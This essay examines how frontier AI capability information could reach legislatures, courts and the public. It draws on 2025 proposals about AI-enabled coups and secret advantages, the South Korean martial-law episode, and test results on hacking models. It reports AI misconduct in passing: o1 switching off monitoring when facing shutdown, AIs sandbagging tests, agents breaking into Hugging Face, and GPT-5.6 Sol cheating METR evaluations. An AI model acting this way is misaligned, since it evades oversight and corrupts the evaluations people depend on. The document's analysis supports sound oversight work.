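# Sharing frontier AI capability information with legislatures, courts and the public

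## How outsiders learn what a frontier AI system can do, and what was proposed in 2025

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time. Frontier developers are the companies that build these systems or ones close behind them. There are few such companies because the work takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI as examples from March 2025. During 2025, several authors proposed that frontier developers should tell more people what their systems can do, including legislators, outside experts and the public.

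Developers learn what a frontier AI system can do by testing it, because they don't specify its abilities in advance. They train a neural network, which means that a program adjusts billions of numbers until the network handles its training material well. The first evidence of a new ability is therefore usually a test result on the company's own computers. Outsiders learn about the system's abilities either from the company's account of such results or from their own experiments once they can use the system.

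### Capability tests and system cards

A capability test, which people in the field usually call an evaluation, gives the system a set of tasks and scores the results. Some tests measure skill at mathematics or programming, while others check for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers also examine how a system behaves. In one case that Bommasani and colleagues cite, testers gave OpenAI's model o1 information indicating that it would be shut down if it acted on its goal and that someone was monitoring its actions. It tried to switch off the monitoring 5% of the time.

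Developers run these tests with their own staff or contractors, and sometimes let outside evaluators test the system before release. The value of an outside test depends on how long the evaluators get, how deep their access is, who pays them, and what they may publish under their contract.

On the day of release, or soon after, the developer usually publishes a system card (or model card), a document describing what the system can do and what safety work the company has done on it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, treat these cards as industry best practice. When they wrote, publishing one was largely a matter of custom, and developers left gaps in what they disclosed. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index graded 14 major developers on what they made public, and their average scores were 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing the measures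 they take against those risks. Those grades are two years old and cover more than system cards, so they are a rough guide at best.

Releasing a system also lets people check for themselves what it can do, which a system card cannot. Academics, journalists and ordinary users try the product, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that such people are often the first to identify a harm. Companies' terms of service often prohibit this kind of safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for it.

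### Models that stay inside the company

While a model stays inside the company, outsiders have neither a system card nor a product to examine. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company before public release, or without any release. Developers use their newest models internally first, and much of that use is for building the next model. Stix and colleagues note that by 2024 Google was already using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. The internal version may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers get, so a public system card can describe an older, more restricted system than the one staff are using.

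Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group, guesses in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that companies typically announce a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first exists. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) His experience inside one of these companies gives the guess some weight, but he provides no data for it. Stix and colleagues also say they lack information about how companies use their models internally.

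Stix and colleagues and Kokotajlo both expect the gap to widen. Stix and colleagues argue that a company whose model can do the work of AI researchers will pull further ahead and gain little by handing that model to competitors, so it might keep some systems in-house for as long as it uses them. Kokotajlo adds that company leaders will worry about public backlash, rivals speeding up, and a government shutting them down. But companies also have a reason to release their models, since they earn most of their revenue by selling access to them. It is hard to say which motives will prevail, and the answer may differ between companies.

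METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing just before release cannot catch a system that misbehaves during training or while staff are using it internally. It compares the situation with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strong security long before deployment. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal obligations also begin mainly at release, and the law requires minimal disclosure about internal use.

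Stix and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about the law. They reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most cases a court or regulator could read the word "deploy" to include internal use. The EU's AI Act, for instance, covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". But the fact that a law could be read this way does not by itself make companies disclose any test results.

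### Whom the 2025 proposals would tell

The proposals differ most over who should receive the information. This matters because state power is divided among branches, and each branch can use its powers only on matters it knows about. The executive runs the government and includes the president or prime minister, the ministries, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The legislature makes laws, approves spending and can summon officials to explain themselves, and in many countries it can remove the head of government. Courts decide disputes, and in doing so can rule that an official acted unlawfully or, in many countries, that a statute breaches the constitution. The executive can also check the other branches. A US president, for example, can veto bills and nominates federal judges, subject to Senate confirmation.

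*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought on 15 April 2025, describes how a small group could rely on advanced AI to seize state power illegitimately. One possible route it identifies is a capability that only a few people can use. The paper's many proposed remedies include telling others about AI capabilities, setting rules against AI systems assisting coups, auditing for hidden loyalties, tightening security against senior insiders, and sharing use of the systems themselves.

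From the standpoint of preventing a coup, they write, it would be ideal to make the information public. They accept that this will sometimes endanger national security, enable misuse or expose a company's intellectual property. In those cases they still call it essential that several trusted parties receive the information:

- a significant number of the AI project's own employees
- officials in the executive
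- representatives in the legislature, "including multiple people from all major parties"
- expert bodies, such as AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test advanced models) and independent auditing organisations

They would add academics, allied countries, civil society representatives and journalists where possible. They apply all this to models that a company uses only internally, since those models might build the next generation.

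Davidson and colleagues do not include courts in their list of recipients, but they do give them a role elsewhere. If a government merged frontier development into one centralised project, they would want several governmental bodies to oversee it, "including legislative committees and courts". In an appendix on autonomous weapons, they raise the possibility that a court could veto unlawful orders. They also discuss capability access, meaning permission to use a system and not just information about what it can do. Here they recommend sharing dangerous capabilities with representatives of "both branches of government", by which they seem to mean the executive and the legislature. A court overseeing a centralised project would presumably need to learn what the project's systems can do, but the list of recipients does not provide for this.

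Kokotajlo also fears that a small group will hold a secret, but he would share the information with everyone. He published his post after *AI 2027*, the scenario his group released in April 2025, though he had had a draft for a year. He predicts that, by default, only a few teams inside the company, its leadership and some selected people from the executive branch will know about the most advanced systems. Under his proposal, once a company's systems reach agreed scores on certain benchmarks, it would post its best internal results on a public leaderboard. It would publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that its systems will not cause a catastrophe, and keep it up to date. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, which is capability access and goes much further than sharing information. He would not release the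 model weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because terrorists could then run the system.

The AI Futures Project post mentions Congress only when discussing the Manhattan Project, which hid from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide from the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo proposes no separate channel to legislators, so they would see the same leaderboard as the public. He says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in any particular set of policies. He used to think openness would be harmful because it would feed a race between developers, but he changed his mind when he concluded that the race was happening anyway.

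Part of this goes back to 2024. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, but found they agreed about transparency. Their essay ran in Time on 15 October 2024 and appeared a day later as the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). It proposed telling the public when a developer first observes a major new capability, as measured by the developer's own safety plan. The company would disclose the capability but not the method behind it, and the federal AI Safety Institute could announce it without naming the company. Kokotajlo and Ball already thought it inconsistent with a republican constitution for only the companies and, perhaps, "the upper echelon of the American government" to know about such capabilities.

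Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, also published in April 2025 and also worry that a few people could use an internal system to overthrow an elected government. Their proposal is much narrower. System cards for internal models would go to the staff cleared to use those models and to a selected government agency, which might have a veto over certain high-stakes decisions. The public would get an outline of the safeguards, with minimal or only high-level information about the systems, partly to avoid feeding a race. This fits poorly with the danger they describe, because a government agency normally answers to the head of government, who could be one of the plotters. However, they address their proposals to companies, call their framework a first prototype, and allow for an outside board to supervise internal deployment.

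Newsom asked for the California report in September 2024, the month of his veto. Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led the work, and the final version is dated 17 June 2025. It takes no side on any particular bill. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the public is often best placed to use disclosed information, because government resources are limited and outsiders tend to spot harms first. For some purposes they would limit disclosure to a government agency or a certified auditor. They refer to "policymakers" throughout without separating the legislature from the executive. They support wide disclosure because they want accountability for harm in general, not because they fear a coup.

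The table sets out the recipients that each proposal names for capability information. A dash means that the proposal does not list that recipient.

| Proposal | Executive | Legislature | Courts | Expert bodies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation, October 2024 (forerunner) | AI Safety Institute, as a possible relay | – | – | Scientists, as readers of published safety cases | Yes |
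| Davidson and colleagues, April 2025 | Yes | Yes, from all major parties | – (overseers of a centralised project) | Yes | Ideally everything; otherwise some redacted versions |
| Stix and colleagues, April 2025 | A selected agency | – | – | Only as evaluators bound by confidentiality | Outline of safeguards |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | – (expected to know anyway) | – | – | At least 10,000 outside researchers | Yes |
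| Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025 | An agency, in some cases | – ("policymakers") | – | Certified auditors, in some cases | Often the preferred recipient |

Only Davidson and colleagues single out legislators, then, and nobody in the table would send capability information to a court.

Others, not all of them in the table, asked for disclosure in more general terms. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes a growing coalition of experts, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* summarises a paper, led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, proposing that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Anthropic, itself a developer, backed transparency requirements for safety frameworks and system cards in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*,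 published by July 2025, to inform both policymakers and the public. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) listed public information about evaluations and risks among possible safeguards, along with giving models to the government for national-security testing before release. He would regulate the company rather than the individual model, so that the rules could cover everything the firm builds, whether for customers or for its own staff.

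## Why a secret advantage held by one office is thought dangerous

Davidson and colleagues want legislators, officials and outside experts to learn about new AI capabilities because they fear what a single office could do with one that nobody else knew about. A secret advantage is a capability that one office or small group can use and that the people meant to check that group don't know about. The office might be a president's staff, an intelligence agency or the executive suite of an AI company. Davidson and colleagues use the broader term "exclusive access", which also covers capabilities that only one group can use but the whole country knows about.

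### What separates it from similar cases

From 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and after Hiroshima this was public knowledge. Congress could therefore debate who should control them, and in 1946 it passed a law giving them to a civilian commission. A publicly known advantage can still lead to a coup. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Tom Davidson said that a president could do everything "in plain sight" by claiming a legitimate reason for each step. But when an advantage is public, people who object to it at least know what they are objecting to.

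A secret advantage differs from ordinary state secrecy because it hides the ability itself from the legislators and judges who check the executive. Governments hide the positions of submarines and the names of informants, mostly for good reasons, but legislators and judges still know that the submarines and informants exist and roughly what they are for. A classified programme becomes a secret advantage if nobody outside the office running it has heard of it and the office could use it against them.

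Davidson and colleagues also worry about "secret loyalties", where someone trains an AI system to serve one person while it appears to serve everybody. People may know what such a system can do without knowing whom it works for. Test scores wouldn't reveal this, so an auditor would have to search the model, its training data and the code that produced it. Secret loyalties and secret capabilities can also make each other worse. A system loyal to its maker could deliberately do badly on tests to hide its abilities, and a company with a secret lead in AI research could plant loyalties that outsiders lack the tools to find.

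### The argument in five premises

Davidson and colleagues don't set out the case for sharing capability information as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. A few people could come to control much stronger AI than anyone else has.
2. They could hide how strong it is.
3. Others cannot counter a capability they don't know about.
4. If others did know, enough of them would be able and willing to act.
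5. Telling them would not cause a worse harm.

The argument concludes that developers should share capability information with legislatures, courts and the public. Its last premise depends mainly on what thieves and foreign states could do with that information. Davidson and colleagues respond briefly that developers should tell only trusted recipients whatever would be unsafe to publish. The other premises depend on how companies, governments and armies behave.

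### How a few people could get ahead and hide it

Cost is the clearest reason to expect fewer developers. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run, the computation that produces a model, will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Data centres could cost hundreds of billions. A model is expensive to build, but serving each additional customer costs little, which tends to favour a single large supplier.

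Like Stix and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues expect a company whose models can do the work of AI researchers to pull ahead. They add that the company could use its lead to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage them.

A government could also merge the companies' work into one project to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. Davidson and colleagues note that a congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI. They think such a project could stay ahead for years. Without competitors for customers, it would have less reason to let anyone else use its best systems.

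By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard set of science questions. That shows that few companies compete at the top, but it doesn't show that the number is falling. Davidson and colleagues see a serious risk even with several developers of similar strength, because power can also concentrate inside a company.

When they wrote, many employees at the leading companies could use models with few safeguards. They expect companies to restrict this access as models become more dangerous. A chief executive could demand an exemption on grounds of productivity, and a head of state on grounds of national security. Replacing researchers with AI systems would also remove the people who need access to do their jobs. Davidson told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a leader who secretly diverted 1% of a company's computing power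 to plotting would have the equivalent of a million clever, hard-working people on the task. The figure assumes that the company can run hundreds of millions of copies of a system as good as top human experts, so it describes a possible future company rather than one in 2025.

Concealment would also become easier as developers stop needing hundreds of researchers, since secrets usually get out through people. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that really big secrets are hard to keep because employees move between companies. Davidson agreed that a company that told all its staff to keep quiet about a coup would fail.

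It could also begin with something minor. Davidson's example to 80,000 Hours was a company that uses vague agreements as an excuse not to report an impressive new strategy capability. He also brought up Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and made the car run cleanly only during the test. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, thought many engineers and managers must have been involved. The fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. They could do that because anyone could get hold of the cars, whereas outsiders can test a model in internal deployment only if the developer lets them.

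### What each check could do if it knew

An army can partly protect itself against an unknown capability by buying from several suppliers and keeping a simple off-switch, and Davidson and colleagues recommend both. But such precautions cost money and slow people down, and officials are more willing to accept that when they can point to a definite threat. Some defences also require knowing the specific weakness, since programmers can't repair a flaw they haven't found.

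In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a president and a few senior officials keep the most advanced hacking system to themselves while the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks the army's systems, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. A milder version makes it easier to see what knowledge adds. In this version, a security office answering to a president has an AI system that finds and exploits software flaws faster than anyone can repair them, and can get into most government and military networks. The army still consists of people, but it relies on those networks for its orders. The president is in a dispute with the legislature.

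The table sets out what each check could do, depending on who knows about the system and who can use it.

| Check | Only the office knows | All branches know, but the office alone controls it | All know, and several bodies can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Ask general questions; cut a budget without knowing what it pays for | Hold hearings, ban domestic use, fund the system only if a second body approves each use, remove a president who breaks the rules | Have its own experts test whether the office's assurances are true |
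| Courts | Rule on visible results, such as an emergency decree, possibly on false evidence about who caused the emergency | Hear a challenge to the use of the system and order the office to keep records | Appoint experts who can check the office's account of an intrusion |
| Armed forces and other agencies | Make routine repairs; perhaps mistake an attack for a fault or a foreign operation | Take vital systems off the network and confirm unusual orders in person | Find and repair flaws before the office exploits them |
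| Independent auditors | Nothing, because they don't know there is anything to audit | Inspect whatever records the office hands over | Run the system themselves and look for traces of its use |

An officer might receive an order, with all the right codes, to surround the legislature. If only the president's office knows about its system for forging orders, he has no special reason to suspect a forgery. Once he knows that someone in that office can forge orders, he can drive to headquarters and ask whether this one is real, which takes very little effort and doesn't require access to the system.

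Knowing about the capability doesn't protect the other branches from it. The office could read legislators' messages, alter the records it has promised to keep, and find out which officers intend to refuse. A legislature might ban domestic use and be unable to tell whether the office had obeyed. Letting others use the system would help, but every new user could also steal, leak or misuse it. Davidson and colleagues would therefore give strong cyber capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems, and would have several parties monitor even defensive use. In practice, the last column would mean that the army's network defenders and a few outside experts had the system, and legislators wouldn't need a hacking tool of their own.

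### Whether people who knew would act

The argument also depends on people actually doing the things the table lists as possible. Davidson and colleagues think almost everyone would find a coup abhorrent, including the people with the power to stop one. Nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to support safeguards now. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that his main reason for thinking a coup probably won't happen is that power is widely spread today and the people who hold it don't want to lose it.

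A shared interest in resisting may not be enough, however. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as contests over expectations. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most of them side with whoever they think will win. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, people start to believe it, and the plotters gain the support they claimed. Davidson argued on AXRP that a tenth of an army could defeat a majority who would rather resist, because each unit is unsure what the others will do.

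If Singh is right, it matters whether people know that others know. Ten party leaders who have each had a private briefing, and may not mention it to anyone, are almost as isolated as the soldier in his barracks. But publicity can also help the plotter. Davidson described to 80,000 Hours a company with so many robot factories that it could quickly switch to making weapons. He thought the threat alone might win the company power once people widely recognised it. People who learn of an overwhelming advantage may decide that resistance is hopeless. The argument for telling them is therefore stronger early on, while they can still limit the advantage.

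#### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea is a recent case in which people knew what was happening and did act. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television. A decree then banned all activity by the National Assembly and the political parties, and soldiers and police went to the assembly building. Legislators climbed the fence to get in, and staff blocked doorways with furniture. About two and a half hours after the broadcast, the 190 of 300 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law. The constitution obliges the president to comply with such a vote, and Yoon announced before dawn that he would lift it. The assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

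Some officers held back as well. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he was ordered to drag legislators out, and that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the assembly. Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the army's special forces, testified that Yoon had told him by telephone to remove the people inside, which Yoon disputed. The Constitutional Court said the assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

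This supports the claim that others would act, but the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. Yoon had to announce martial law for anyone to obey it, so every legislator heard about it within minutes and knew that the others had too. The constitution gave them a specific power, and the soldiers were people, who could stall. A president with a secret hacking system wouldn't need to announce anything, and robots trained to obey him wouldn't stall.

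From August 2024, opposition legislators said publicly that the government was preparing for martial law. The presidential office dismissed the claim, and a bill to tighten the martial law act had not passed when the president declared martial law in December. The legislators had no proof and could do little, though their suspicion may have helped some of them react quickly on the night. A legislature that hears rumours of a secret AI capability could end up in the same position.

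Resistance to coups also often fails. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that there were about 400 attempted coups in the second half of the twentieth century and that more than 200 succeeded. Most were outside mature democracies, so the success rate doesn't directly apply to the countries where frontier developers work. But it does suggest that people can't be counted on to resist a coup merely because it is illegal and visible.

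### Three objections

The argument concerns capabilities that nobody had when its proponents wrote. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought that AI would need abilities "far beyond" those of the time before it notably raised the risk of a coup. They favoured preparing anyway because those abilities might arrive quickly, and close together, once AI speeds up its own development.

The objection is also stronger for some capabilities than others, and it is weakest for hacking, the capability in the thought experiment. Davidson expects AI to be particularly good at hacking, because it's quick to check whether an attack has worked. On AXRP he said he was surprised by studies in which AI scored close to the most persuasive humans, although he was recalling them from memory. He expected strategic planning to come later, because it's hard to practise on real political systems. He also doubts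 that an AI system could talk anyone into anything, since people mostly rely on sources they have trusted for years. These were his views in 2025, and models have improved a good deal since.

Another objection is that a determined leader would abolish the disclosure. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power, but reply that this would harm other powerful people, who might resist. It would also be hard to hide, because a committee would notice when its reports stopped arriving.

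Their other reply is that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance. Preventing such chances might therefore stop most attempts, even if a determined person could remove the safeguards. Davidson described to 80,000 Hours how such a chance might arise. A very influential person keeps seeking more influence, with no plan to overthrow anybody, until an AI adviser offers a nearly foolproof way to take over the country.

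History gives this some support, since coups have been common where plotters had good prospects and very rare in mature democracies. But the same pattern would appear if fewer people in mature democracies wanted a coup. Some people also don't wait for an easy chance. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, went to prison for it, and won the 1998 presidential election. Davidson says Chávez then removed nearly all the checks on his power over the next ten or twenty years. A disclosure rule would probably do little against someone like that, particularly if he had a majority behind him.

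The last objection is that knowledge without power changes nothing, and some legislators have known about a secret programme and been unable to stop it. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that people who see the danger coming may still lose the political fight, especially if the evidence is ambiguous and powerful interests want to press on. This is a good objection to disclosure alone, but Davidson and colleagues also want to spread decisions about AI among more people and share access to capabilities. Disclosure is still needed, because a legislature needs something definite to vote on and an officer needs to know what he is refusing to do.

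### Davidson's estimates

Filan asked Davidson on AXRP how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was. He answered "10%, but it's very made up", and gave roughly the same probability to AI systems taking over by themselves. He thought it fairly likely that very few companies would develop superintelligent systems, meaning systems far better than any human, and that their leaders would want somewhat more power. He was less sure that any of them would take a really egregious step, or that the plan would work if they did. He suggested 40% for each of these last two steps, which gives 16%, and less once the fairly likely steps are included. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the government, and one might add the two probabilities.

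He was more reluctant with 80,000 Hours, saying that any percentage would be made up but that he wouldn't be confident in a figure below 1%. Wiblin put the chance a fair bit higher.

Neither interviewer disputed the numbers, but Filan questioned one of the steps behind them. He argued that a company that can train an AI system to hide its loyalty to the company ought to worry that the system is also hiding goals of its own. Someone with a comfortable life might not accept even a 5% chance of handing power to such a system. Davidson wasn't convinced, but he agreed that companies with this worry would be more hesitant to push their systems into the army. He added that a modern army would use hundreds of different AI systems in complicated combinations, and that it might be very hard to build them all so that one small group could control them.

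The 10% covers every route to a coup, including some that don't require secrecy. Davidson thinks a president could succeed just by getting the army to adopt robots that openly obey him. He called exclusive access on its own "a lot less clear" as a route, and expected anyone who had it to use it mainly for advice on getting loyal systems into the army and the government. He didn't estimate how much of the 10% depends on secrecy, or how far disclosure would reduce it.

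## What capability information is and how it can be checked

Disclosure helps only if it covers the facts that matter and recipients can check it. A developer could accurately report that its newest product scored low on a hacking test, but omit that a much stronger version had finished training the week before. The low score could also be the result of poor testing, whether deliberate or accidental. Legislators who relied on that report might be worse off than if they had heard nothing, because they would wrongly believe they knew what the developer's systems could do.

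### Five kinds of information

Davidson and colleagues want developers to share five kinds of information: what their systems can do, how people use the systems, how they intend the systems to behave, what safeguards exist against a coup, and how large they think the risk of a coup is.

They single out capabilities in AI research, military research, hacking, strategy and persuasion. A developer that published only its models' scores in mathematics and programming, which customers like to see, would leave out most of this list.

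Information about use covers who is running a system, for what purpose, and with how much compute (computing power). Compute determines how many copies of a model someone can run and affects how well each copy performs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, let several models use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, on a simulated network attack. Anthropic had announced one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and its results were still improving at that limit, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. So a legislator who knows a model's test score, but not how much compute the president's office has, may underestimate what that office can do with the model.

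Davidson and colleagues would give trusted outsiders the details of how AI is used for military work and AI research, and publish a redacted version. Companies and governments would probably resist this more than anything else on the list, since a record of who uses AI and for what purpose would reveal much of what they plan.

A model spec is a document stating how a developer intends its AI system to behave. Davidson and colleagues imagine army robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first when the two conflict. A legislator could spot that gap by reading the spec, without any technical knowledge. Davidson and colleagues think users should always see the spec. For military systems and AI research, they think several outside parties should see the full text and the public should see a redacted version. Because a spec states only what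 the developer intends, they also want developers to publish how well their models follow it.

Safeguards include logging what staff ask a model to do and requiring several people to approve access to a version without the usual restrictions. Another proposed safeguard, which outsiders could help to check quite easily, is a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The developer computes it right after training and stores copies in several safe places. If a parliamentary clerk held one of those copies, an auditor could later recompute the fingerprint and compare the two. A match would show that nobody had tampered with the model since. It wouldn't show that the model was sound when training ended, because a secret loyalty planted during training would already be in the weights when the first fingerprint was computed.

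The developer's own risk assessment gives critics specific claims to dispute, though it may seem the least useful of the five because few companies will report that their own chief executive poses a risk. Anthropic already writes such assessments, which it calls Risk Reports, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several METR reviews of them over the previous year.

### Access, weights and incident reports

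An outside test often combines capability information with capability access. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided information by supplying updated answers to a questionnaire about its key claims. It also provided access by letting METR run the model over the internet, including a version without the usual safeguards, and read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI still held the model on its own computers and could have ended the arrangement at any time.

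Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need the developer's permission to run as many copies as their chips allow, or to train the model further until it stops refusing requests. Telling a committee what a model can do doesn't require handing over the weights, so the danger of the weights being stolen isn't by itself an argument against telling them.

An incident report describes what a system has already done. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, documented the incident. Such a report can reveal an ability unknown to outsiders, but only after the event. A law that required only incident reports would also miss a system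 that had never misbehaved but would carry out the same attack if its owner asked.

### One hacking ability at four levels of detail

Suppose a developer finds that its model can break into computer networks without human help. It could describe this ability to outsiders in more or less detail. The table shows an example description at each level of detail and what a legislator, a judge or a newspaper reader without technical training could do with it.

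| Level of detail | Example | What a non-expert could do |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "The model crosses our threshold for serious cyber risk." | Ask what the developer promised to do at that point, and whether it has done it |
| Score on a standard test | "It took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts." | Compare the model with earlier ones and with competitors; ask an expert what the test leaves out |
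| Classes of target | "Once inside, it can take over small, poorly defended company networks by itself." | Ask which hospitals, local councils and ministries run networks like that, and pay for better security |
| Working method | The steps and code for breaking into a particular program | Pass it to the people who maintain the program |

Thresholds are easy to understand and reveal little sensitive information, but developers write their own. METR concluded, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. Another company could use "Critical" for a less severe capability. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how far past the threshold a model is, so a legislature told that two models had crossed it could not tell from this if the second was much stronger.

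For most recipients, the classes of target are more useful, because recipients can act on them. The wording still matters, because a model may be better at exploiting flaws in software, meaning writing attacks that use them, than at finding them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes this distinction. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend on a combination of about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation. The model's lead in finding flaws was less clear. Companies with early access recorded many more serious flaws than before, but Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software on which people had already used several AI tools, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

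A minister deciding what to pay for would need to know which kinds of flaws AI helps attackers exploit, not just that a model is "very good at hacking". If AI mainly helps them exploit flaws that are already public, the government should make its departments install updates within days, not months. If AI also finds flaws that nobody knew about, no update exists yet, and the government needs people to look for them in its own systems before attackers do.

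A working attack method is the most dangerous kind of capability information to share, and also the easiest to check, because an expert can run the code and see whether the attack works. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises relatively few false alarms partly because a model that can build a working attack can check that a flaw is real. Legislators don't need the method themselves. An auditor could run it and confirm to them that the model can attack the classes of target the developer listed.

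### How far a score can be trusted

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, takes 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In AISI's first round of tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

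The network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, was meant to resemble industrial control systems. The model got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

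Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower. Ten attempts are too few to show that the model had become twice as good at The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally able, a split of six to three or wider in the newer one's favor would still occur by chance nearly one time in five (on Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). The new success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

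An attacker who can retry might not care much whether each attempt succeeds 3 times in 10 or 6 times in 10. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 83% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one. In a defended network, though, the first failed attempt might alert somebody.

The name "Mythos Preview" thus covered two versions of different strength. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why some people said in 2026 that the model was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They were relying on results from the earlier version, which was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had given its partners the later one. Anyone who reports a capability to a legislature should therefore say which version they tested and when.

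Some tests also stop measuring ability well once models become too good at them. AISI uses a set of shorter hacking tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that the model can complete at a given success rate. AISI estimates a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at an 80% success rate. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, so the test could barely set an upper limit on its ability. Without the token limit, success rates become so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models, and says that this understates what they can do.

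#### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on its tests. METR gives models software tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR had detected less cheating in every other public model it had tested the same way.

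METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, as it usually does. Excluding them raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

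METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. A developer that wanted to look harmless could have accurately quoted the first, and a competitor's lobbyist could have accurately quoted the last. METR still reached a conclusion that a legislator could use: the model wasn't significantly beyond others in software and research and wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible. This conclusion, the most useful part of the independent evaluation, rested on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI itself had supplied.

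#### Two test set-ups for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are the software that feeds a model information and carries out its moves.

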